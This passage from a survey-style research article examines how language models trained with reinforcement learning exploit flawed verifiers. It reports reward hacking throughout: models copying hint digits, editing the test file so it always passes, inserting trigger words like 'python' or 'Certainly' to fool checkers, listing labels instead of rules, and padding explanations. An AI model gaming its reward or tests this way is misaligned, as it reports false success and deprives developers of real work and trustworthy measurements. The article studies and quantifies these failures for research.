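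For three answers with separate scores, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The threshold is then one half again, but other vectors give different thresholds.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on contextual bandits, in which a policy chooses one response to each prompt and receives a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected responses. Four numerical features described each response, and the policy learned one weight per feature, shared across all responses. The first feature averaged 1 for correct responses and accepted errors, and 0 for rejected responses. The second averaged +1 for accepted errors, −1 for correct responses and −0.5 for rejected responses.

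Training raises the weight of a feature if accepted responses have more of it, on average, than rejected ones. On the second feature, the accepted average is 2q − 1, which exceeds the rejected average of −0.5 when q is above 25 percent. Training then raises the feature's weight, which favours errors over correct responses. This happens at q = 30 percent, even though correct responses still outnumber errors by more than two to one among the accepted responses. The rejected responses resemble the correct ones on this feature, so training that moves the model away from rejected responses also moves it away from correct ones.

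All the runs started at 67 percent acceptance. In the table, the leakage, the bias and the two rates describe the start of training, and the last column gives what Moya and colleagues found over the whole run. The two rates follow from the formulas above.

| q at start | Leakage | Hack bias | Change in g from rising a | Change in g from changing q | Correctness over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
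| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | +0.048 | +0.008 | rises |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.035 | −0.006 | rises, then falls |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +0.031 | −0.037 | falls |

When training starts at 30 percent, the share of errors grows immediately, but correctness improves for a while because acceptance is rising quickly. Correctness later declines because the hack bias has grown and acceptance has less room to rise. Moya and colleagues found the same three patterns with a small neural network that learned its own features.

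They also changed only the rejected responses, keeping the initial share of errors at 30 percent. When the rejected responses averaged −1.5 on the second feature, leakage was positive and correctness began to fall after a brief rise. When they averaged +0.5, correctness and acceptance improved together. Correctness can therefore rise in one model and fall in another with the same acceptance rate and share of errors if their rejected mistakes differ, so a developer can't forecast the outcome from a and q alone.

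Experiments on language models also point to these two influences. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in a verifier and let the model trigger them with certain behaviour. It concludes that their effect depended mainly on how common the behaviour was at the start and how well it aligned with the true reward. The first factor corresponds to the initial share of errors, and the second roughly to leakage.

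Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured the effect of shared parameters more directly. They trained models to say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. The verdict "correct" was always rewarded, even on a buggy function, but "buggy" was rewarded only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. "Correct" was therefore the right answer on some tasks and an accepted error on others. They used the models' gradients to estimate how much an update on one task changes the verdict on another. In a similar experiment on logical derivations, training the model to give a verdict where it was right also taught it to give that verdict where it was wrong. The estimated effect was 1.03 times that of training on other tasks where the verdict was wrong.

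When correct functions were removed from its training, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified 92 percent of the buggy functions after ten steps, compared with 26 percent when they were included. This was a single run, and by step 30 the model also called every correct function buggy.

The influence of the other tasks can also fade. In the logic task, instances where the rewarded verdict is correct stop producing updates once the model nearly always gets them right. In runs where the reward moderately favoured the honest answer, honesty fell from 99 percent to between 84 and 94 percent, then recovered to at least 94. Proposition 3.2 describes a single moment in training, so a share of errors that is growing at that moment may not keep growing.

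### A language model and a two-digit check

Moya and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with sampled answers and ordinary optimiser steps. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair. With the rule 1 → 12 and 2 → 21, for example, the input 112212 becomes 121221211221. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits but the wrong first ten, so a model that copies the hint earns the full reward for a wrong answer.

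The model first learned from written examples, some of which deliberately showed the error. In the main version, 30 percent of the examples in the last stage solved the task, 30 percent copied the hint, and 40 percent ended in a wrong digit that the verifier rejects. GRPO training then ran for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers to each prompt, for a total of 320 answers. The table gives averages over five runs, measured on separate test prompts.

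| Examples (correct / copied hint / rejected) | Stage | a | g | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | after GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | after GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If each attempt cost $1, GRPO in the main version would have cut the cost per accepted answer from $1.44 to $1.01 but raised the cost per genuine success from $3.28 to about $45. The model could learn the task, since correctness reached 97.2 percent when Moya and colleagues added a correction based on audits of accepted answers.

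The experiment shows that the effect survives sampling noise and finite steps, but its design made that result very likely. The verifier doesn't check five sixths of the answer, the prompt contains an error the model can copy, and copying is much easier than applying the rule six times. The model had also learned to copy before GRPO began, and more than half of its accepted answers were already wrong. Even the three-answer case with separate scores predicts that q will grow from there, so the digit task doesn't test whether shared parameters can make errors spread from a small minority in a language model. The runs also omitted GRPO's drift penalty, which would have limited how far the model moved, but it holds back increases in correctness as well as increases in errors.

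### Starting from rare errors

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a much lower starting rate of accepted errors. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, but it can also edit the file that tests its answer so that the test always passes. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2 percent cheated, and then trained them with GRPO. The models hardly ever cheated at first, but during training accepted errors rose to a peak of 80 to 90 percent of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

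A low average rate of wrong accepted answers can hide problems on which most accepted answers are already wrong. Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of attempts at every problem. It answers nine out of ten problems correctly 60 percent of the time, but it can't solve the tenth at all. Overall, fewer than 2 percent of its accepted answers are wrong, but on the tenth problem all of them are. If each problem had separate parameters and only one answer of each kind, training would eliminate cheating on the nine problems and make the model cheat on every attempt at the tenth. Acceptance would approach 100 percent, with 10 percent of accepted answers wrong.

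GRPO adds to the pressure from hard problems by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Compared with plain gradient ascent, this division scales up the gradient from a problem with 1 percent acceptance about five times as much as the gradient from a problem with 50 percent acceptance, when groups are large.

A model that learns to edit the test on problems it can't solve may well do the same on problems it can, because it uses the same parameters for both and editing the test works on every problem. This explanation would fit two of Khalifa and colleagues' findings, although they did not test it. They found that o4-mini tended to cheat when it had failed to find a real answer, and that some of the trained models stopped giving correct solutions they had previously been able to give.

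The effect of the same examples varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B went through the same fine-tuning and GRPO training but almost never cheated. Proposition 3.2 allows for this difference because leakage can be strongly negative in one model and positive in another, but nobody has measured the two terms in these models to check whether this explains it.

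## Which verifier errors does training exploit, and which does it tolerate?

Studies of training with faulty verifiers disagree about how much harm the faults do. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed the rewards 20 percent of the time in a coding task, and on average their model finished within one point of models trained on correct rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on wrong answer keys, and it finished about nine points behind one trained on correct keys. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a model trained with a verifier that had one planted flaw finished with 0.6 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent when trained on the same task with an exact verifier.

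Separating two kinds of error resolves much of the disagreement. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as a particular word.

### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to GRPO. If FPR and FNR are the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, and r is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, the acceptance rate is

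a = r(1 − FNR) + (1 − r)·FPR = FPR + J·r, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Youden's index, J, is the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, whose expected value is *a*. If a fraction *r* of the model's answers are correct, a correct answer gets an average reward of 1 − FNR, which is J(1 − *r*) above *a*, and a wrong answer gets an average reward of FPR, which is J·*r* below *a*. With an exact verifier, these distances would be 1 − *r* and *r*, so random error multiplies both by J. The table shows this for a model that is right 25 percent of the time.

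| FPR | FNR | J | a | Correct answer, relative to average | Wrong answer, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 25% | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 37.5% | +0.525 | −0.175 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 57.5% | −0.075 | +0.025 |

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(a(1 − a)). In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, accuracy then changes at the rate

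dr/dt = η · J/√(a(1 − a)) · r²(1 − r)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100 percent, and noise only makes the climb slower. Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

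The prediction holds only if the model sometimes answers correctly at the start and training does not penalize drift from the reference model. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training does not recover the lost accuracy.

With random errors, the cost gap also shrinks as training proceeds. Genuine success is g = r(1 − FNR) and accepted errors are h = FPR(1 − r), so every gain in r raises g and lowers h. With the verifier in the table's second row, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 40 percent when r is 25 percent to 7 percent when r is 75 percent, and the cost ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.07. For the developer, the main drawback of random errors is longer training.

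Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy on separate problems was about 12.8 percent before training. After 1,410 steps, it was 20.8 percent with no flips, 18.6 percent at J = 0.7, 13.4 percent at J = 0, and 0.16 percent at J = −0.1.

At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 percent when all the errors were false rejections but only 14.6 percent when all were false acceptances. A possible explanation from the equation is that when a model is usually wrong, a high false acceptance rate adds many undeserved rewards, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the advantages. At 12.8 percent accuracy, the equation gives an initial speed of 52 percent of the clean speed for false rejections and 23 percent for false acceptances. The measured gains were 40 and 23 percent of the clean gain.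 The match is worse at J = 0.7, where the equation gives 52 percent and the measured gain was 73 percent. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

### How much random error have models tolerated?

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, rewarding each program for the fraction of its three tests that it passed. Each time a problem came up, there was a probability p that they would invert every test result for all 16 answers. Inverting every result reverses the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its clean value. This factor equals J when both error rates are p.

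The clean runs scored 0.890 late in training. The average loss was under one point at the tested noise rates up to 20 percent, 1.4 points at 25 percent and 2.0 points at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the best score in each run was about eight points lower on average. The title is stronger than these results justify. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and there were only 90 validation problems. Models also improved from 0.49 to a best score of 0.60 at 50 percent noise, where J is zero. Plesner and colleagues had not applied noise to a penalty for missing code blocks, so the models could still learn the format. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates may also have come from learning the format.

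Errors that affect answers individually seem to do more damage than errors that affect whole groups at the same rate. With 10 percent noise, the best score averaged 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted single answers, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though the 0.864 average comes from only two runs. Group-level noise either preserves or reverses the ranking of answers within a group, while inverting single answers scrambles it.

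Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. At 50 percent, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning, so a positive J does not guarantee that a real model will learn.

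### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of verifiers in use, most of which are deterministic and so repeat the same mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were the model's own wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems than a model trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. With only 10 percent of the keys wrong, the drop was 1.5 points.

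An earlier study reported a much smaller loss from the same source of wrong keys. Zhu and Kang checked those keys and removed the 16.4 percent that turned out to be correct.

We can reconcile these losses with the theory by calculating J separately for each question. When the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one wrong answer, so J is negative on that question even if its average over the dataset is high. The damage is probably limited because each wrong key rewards a different answer, which leaves the model no single strategy that works on all of them.

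The theory fits another of Zhu and Kang's experiments less well. When the keys were random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The theory predicts hardly any change, because almost no answer matches a random key and J is therefore close to zero.

### Errors that a model can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* studies verifier errors that depend on the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, checked the results exactly, and then added one kind of error to the verifier in each run. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new problems after training. Before training, accuracy was 20.6 percent for the Qwen model and 16.2 percent for the OLMo model.

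| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
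| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The approximate check stopped being useful by about step 50, when the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer and the advantages vanished. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The model opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but improving further earned little extra reward. With "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented output. If every answer contains the trigger and passes, the Qwen accuracies imply a cost ratio of about 1.6 for "Certainly" and about 170 for "python".

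The "python" result contradicts the J theory. That verifier never rejects a correct answer, so J equals 1 − FPR and cannot be negative. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy should never fall, but it fell from 20.6 to 0.6 percent. The theory covers only random errors, whereas here wrong answers containing the word "python" always passed, so training could make them more common.

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score sampled answers with the exact verifier, compute each answer's advantage in the usual way, and average the advantages of those that contain the trigger. If two of four answers are correct, for example, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

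Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. In the example, this product is −0.33 × 0.75 = −0.25. It measures how strongly an exact verifier would encourage or discourage the phrase at the start of training. The original paper treats the two factors separately, and its OLMo3-7B examples show why that is safer.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final accuracy |
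|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt without giving an answer. The second was equally unhelpful but rarer, and it disappeared as correct answers without it became dominant. The last two usually accompany correct arithmetic, so they spread with it until the verifier accepted almost everything and progress stopped. The run with the most negative product collapsed, but the run with the best result had a slightly negative product, so final accuracy can't be calculated from the product. The evidence covers 51 phrases with one run each.

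An error that occurs only some of the time is harder to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" with 80 percent probability, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact verifier. This is probably because a correct answer always earns 1, while the trick earns 0.5 on average. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that cannot explain it, because conditional advantage depends on the exact verifier's rewards and not on how often the planted error occurs.

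Training against a verifier with a lower error rate can also produce a less accurate model. In another experiment, the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they lay on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the models were less accurate than those trained with the full range, probably because training pushed their answers toward the accepted side.

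Models could usually learn to avoid systematic false rejections. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100 percent at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved. The OLMo model stayed in English but added repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally from the same verifier that had ruined training for the other two models.

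### Which way do real verifiers err?

When answer matchers err, they mostly reject correct answers. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accept, fell to 78 percent on the hardest of four datasets in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to match.

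Model judges mostly err in the other direction. When Huang and colleagues used judges to recheck answers that a matcher had rejected, between 10 and 34 percent of a judge's acceptances were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a direct comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500:

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

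A judge's errors are often systematic, and models in training have sometimes gotten judges to accept empty answers. If the judge's errors were random, a J of 0.50 would only slow training.

Test suites written by people also tend to accept incorrect code. But Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote extra tests to repair weak suites, 61.9 percent of those tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

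A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not reliably predict how well it will work in training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training with some judges improved the model by more than three points over training with a matcher. The judge they trained themselves was more accurate than the off-the-shelf ones, but the model exploited it more. Plesner and colleagues replaced their coding tests with judges. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a best score of 0.871, close to the clean score of 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, and then its score fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct work, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. Each judge was used in only one run, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

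The most favourable evidence for judges comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, with various judges checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models then scored the results. Training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge gave scores within one point of those from the best judge on average, and captured 95 percent of the available improvement. Choosing the judge by a rule that favoured the cheapest adequate one lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 in one setting.

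These results show that a cheap judge can work well, but not how a developer could recognise one in advance. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing how the trained models had scored. On the harder medical questions, Gemma and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models almost equally well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.76. Yet training with Gemma was among the most successful options, while a Qwen3 8B model that served as its own judge ended up worse than before training. The frontier models may also miss some of the same errors as the cheaper judges, in which case the scores would not reflect those errors.

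### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow training, although they can lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed or a drift penalty applies. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger, such as wrong answer keys, erode accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The leaky MBPP tests that Zhang studied also belong in this group, because they inflated rewards without measurably lowering accuracy on new problems. Systematic false positives lead to plateaus or collapse when the model can produce their trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

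This explains the conflicting titles well but is less useful for predicting which errors a model will exploit. The same error may be exploitable by one model and harmless with another, as the "python" trigger was. Developers often learn that an error is exploitable only after a model has exploited it. They could use conditional advantage to find out earlier, but computing it requires an exact verifier, which they usually lack.

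The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, most tasks are mathematical, and the models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Several central results rest on one run or one pairing of model and judge. The reliance on Qwen matters because Qwen models sometimes improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though J is zero when rewards are random. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

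One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. High scores on that benchmark after noisy training are therefore weak evidence that a model learned from the noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

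## How large does the gap become when the true reward is observed?

In ordinary training, a developer sees how often the verifier accepts an answer but not how often the accepted answers are right. Three experiments from 2026 recorded both. In each, one scorer set the reward while a stricter one scored the model's answers without affecting training.

In an experiment with Python programs, about 15 percent of accepted answers were wrong both early and late in training, so counting accepted answers as successes overstated the number of successes by a nearly constant factor. In experiments with logic puzzles and with explanations of access decisions, the gap grew because the models learned to raise the reward without doing the task. A growing gap changes what a model learns, and a correction measured early in training soon becomes inaccurate.

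### A standing gap in Python tests

Zhang trained five pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in the tests that set the reward. One was rewarded for passing the original MBPP tests, and the other for passing the much larger set of extended tests. All the models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and trained with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 problems. Zhang preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data. The original tests would count as harmless if they lowered accuracy on new problems by less than 1.5 points and if the share of accepted answers that were wrong did not rise during training.

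The results met both conditions. The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On 292 held-out problems, which Zhang scored with the extended tests, they averaged 0.20 points lower, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Both groups had improved by two to three points on the held-out MBPP problems, so a failure to learn does not explain the small difference. With only five pairs, though, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of up to 1.5 points.

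Of all the programs written during training on the original tests, 58.8 percent passed those tests, and 50.0 percent also passed the extended tests. The 8.8 percent that passed only the original tests are accepted errors, and they make up 15.0 percent of accepted programs. If passing both sets of tests counts as correct, the ratio of accepted programs to correct ones is 1.18. Zhang's audit confirmed only about half of the accepted errors as wrong code, and counting only those as errors lowers the ratio to about 1.08.

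The ratio barely changed during training, rising from 1.17 in the first quarter to 1.18 in the last, as the share of accepted programs that were wrong went from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B and again found no growth. New runs of 800 steps with these two models gave the same result. This is good evidence of no growth for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama test would have missed a rise of four points about 63 percent of the time.

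The errors were also predictable before training. In a static leakiness audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and calculated each problem's leakiness, the fraction of programs passing the original tests that failed the extended ones. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of programs accepted during training that were wrong. On the 77 training problems where the audit had found errors, 45.9 percent of accepted programs were wrong, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest.

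The audit is less reliable on problems that the untrained model rarely passes, because its score is based on very few programs. Training later produced accepted errors on 74 problems where the audit had found none. Leakiness is also a poor predictor of harm to the model. On leaky held-out problems, the Qwen models trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind their partners, but the DeepSeek-Coder models finished 1.39 points ahead of theirs.

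Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made. Zhang looked at 11 problems with persistent accepted errors and sampled new programs from the three untrained models. On nine of the problems, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted errors as among the trained models'. The trained models also did not converge on particular wrong programs. On the problem with the most accepted errors, all 55 programs the audit confirmed as wrong were different.

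In 11.9 percent of the GRPO groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so the reward favoured only wrong code. Even so, the share of errors did not grow.

Zhang sensibly concludes that developers should measure ability on problems the model has not trained on, but doing so would not remove this gap. The original tests are also leaky on 47 of the 128 held-out MBPP problems, so they would accept wrong programs there too. The held-out scores avoided this inflation because Zhang used the extended tests.

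### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied an error that a model can repeat on every task. In their puzzles, the model sees descriptions of trains and the direction each one travels, and must write a logical rule that explains the directions. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, the rule could be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model could instead write "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction will accept this list, although it contains no rule.

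Isomorphic perturbation testing detects such lists by checking the same answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. For example, train0 might become t1. The rule about red cars still works in the copy, but the list fails because the copy has no train0. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

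The method needs only the model's answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches lists disguised as general rules, such as one from GPT-5 whose condition was that the train contain one of several cars identified by name. The test would miss a convoluted rule that memorises the colours and shapes of the given trains, because renaming doesn't change those. The share of answers that pass both checks is therefore an upper limit on the share that give a genuine rule.

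Helff and colleagues gave finished models one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, which spanned four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The table below uses 83 for high effort because the counts by difficulty add up to that figure. Both checks give yes-or-no verdicts, and the researchers recorded what each model cost to run, so the results can be converted into prices.

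| Model and effort | Passes both checks | Shortcuts | Cost per accepted answer | Cost per genuine success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low | 54.8% | 0% | 0.74¢ | 0.74¢ | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 67.8% | 3.2% | 1.63¢ | 1.70¢ | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 79.5% | 8.3% | 3.19¢ | 3.52¢ | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | 36.8% | 0.34¢ | 0.60¢ | 1.78 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 12.6¢ | 12.6¢ | 1.00 |

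GPT-5 nano costs less than half as much per accepted answer as GPT-5 mini at low effort, but only about 20 percent less per genuine success.

The averages also understate the problem on hard puzzles. On the hardest quarter, GPT-5 mini at high effort found a rule 44 percent of the time and took a shortcut 23.6 percent of the time, so the two rates combined were 1.54 times the rate of finding a rule. GPT-5 nano found a rule on 3 percent of these puzzles and took a shortcut on 73.6 percent, which puts the same ratio at about 25.

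The ratio is also higher for the additional answers gained by spending more. Raising GPT-5 mini from medium to high effort cost another $16.44 and produced about 169 more accepted answers, 51 of them shortcuts. Each additional accepted answer cost about 9.8 cents and each additional genuine success about 14 cents, a ratio of 1.43. Most of the extra answers were genuine, but models may also use extra computation to find shortcuts, as Helff and colleagues suggest.

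These comparisons don't establish that RLVR caused the shortcuts. The models classed as trained without RLVR produced none, but for commercial models the researchers only presumed how they were trained. Among open models, OLMo-3.1 32B had more RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B and produced 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model produced none. But OLMo-3.1 32B also solved only 81 percent of the easiest puzzles, compared with 99 percent for OLMo-3 32B, so the two models probably differ in other ways.

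A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded by the original check and the other by the check with new names. They tracked each copy's scores on both checks, on a scale up to 10.

In the copy trained on the original check, the reward and the score with new names rose together until about step 250. After that the reward kept rising while the other score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. The other copy showed almost no gap at any stage. Since the runs differed only in the verifier, the original check very likely caused the shortcuts, although there was only one run of each kind.

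An audit of the first copy at step 200 would have found almost no gap. Each run used 64 H100 processors for about 48 hours, so the second half of training took roughly 1,500 processor-hours. In the first copy, that half greatly increased the reward without making the model better at finding rules. This result can't be converted into a cost ratio because Helff and colleagues report the gap in reward points without giving separate rates of acceptance and genuine success.

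### Padding, saturation, dilution and harmless errors

Helff and colleagues trained against one flawed verifier, while Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues compared seven kinds of verifier on a single task in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They gave a model access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the tool and the destination. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

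The ten features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out the decision for every possible request. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. For every decision, the program lists all the minimal sufficient reasons and uses them to calculate two quantities:

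P = the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason

R = the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers

The true score is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. It measures how faithfully the explanation reflects the policy.

One of the flawed verifiers, the sufficiency proxy, scored only how far the cited features guaranteed the decision. Citing an irrelevant feature never lowers that score, so a model can raise it by padding its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. It covered a complete reason, so R was 1, but P was 3/8. Its true score was 0.55, but the sufficiency proxy gave it 1.00.

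Arunkumar V and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each verifier for 150 steps, with eight explanations per step, and tested it on 96 decisions from policies it had not seen. In one run with the sufficiency proxy, the reported score ended at 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In two runs with the exact reward, true faithfulness reached 0.838 and 0.905.

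They also measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores, with ties counting as half. The measurement uses prepared explanations and requires no trained model. An audit before any training gave a selection error of 0.208 for the sufficiency proxy. The figures in the table come from a second audit, which they ran after these training runs but before repeating the experiment on different hardware. The table also gives the signed gap on the prepared explanations, which is positive when the verifier scores too generously. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

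| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score (start: 0.731) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | improvement |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | padding |
| Recall (R) only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | padding |
| Decision word only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | saturation |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | slight dilution |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | dilution |
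| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | dilution |
| Policy with a missing rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | harmless |
| Merged features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | mostly harmless |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | harmless |

The reward saturated when the verifier checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. Almost every explanation did, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations in a group earned the same reward and GRPO had no training signal. The reported score was a perfect 1.000, but faithfulness had not improved.

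The noisy verifiers randomly misread which features an explanation had cited. With a 15 percent chance of misreading each feature, they misread at least one in about 80 percent of explanations, which weakened the link between faithfulness and reward. Under this dilution, unlike padding, the verifier's reported score was lower than the true one, so it would not have falsely reassured the developer.

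The harmless verifiers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly. A policy with one rule missing, for example, made the average reported score far too low. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, an error that lowers all scores by a similar amount has little effect on training.

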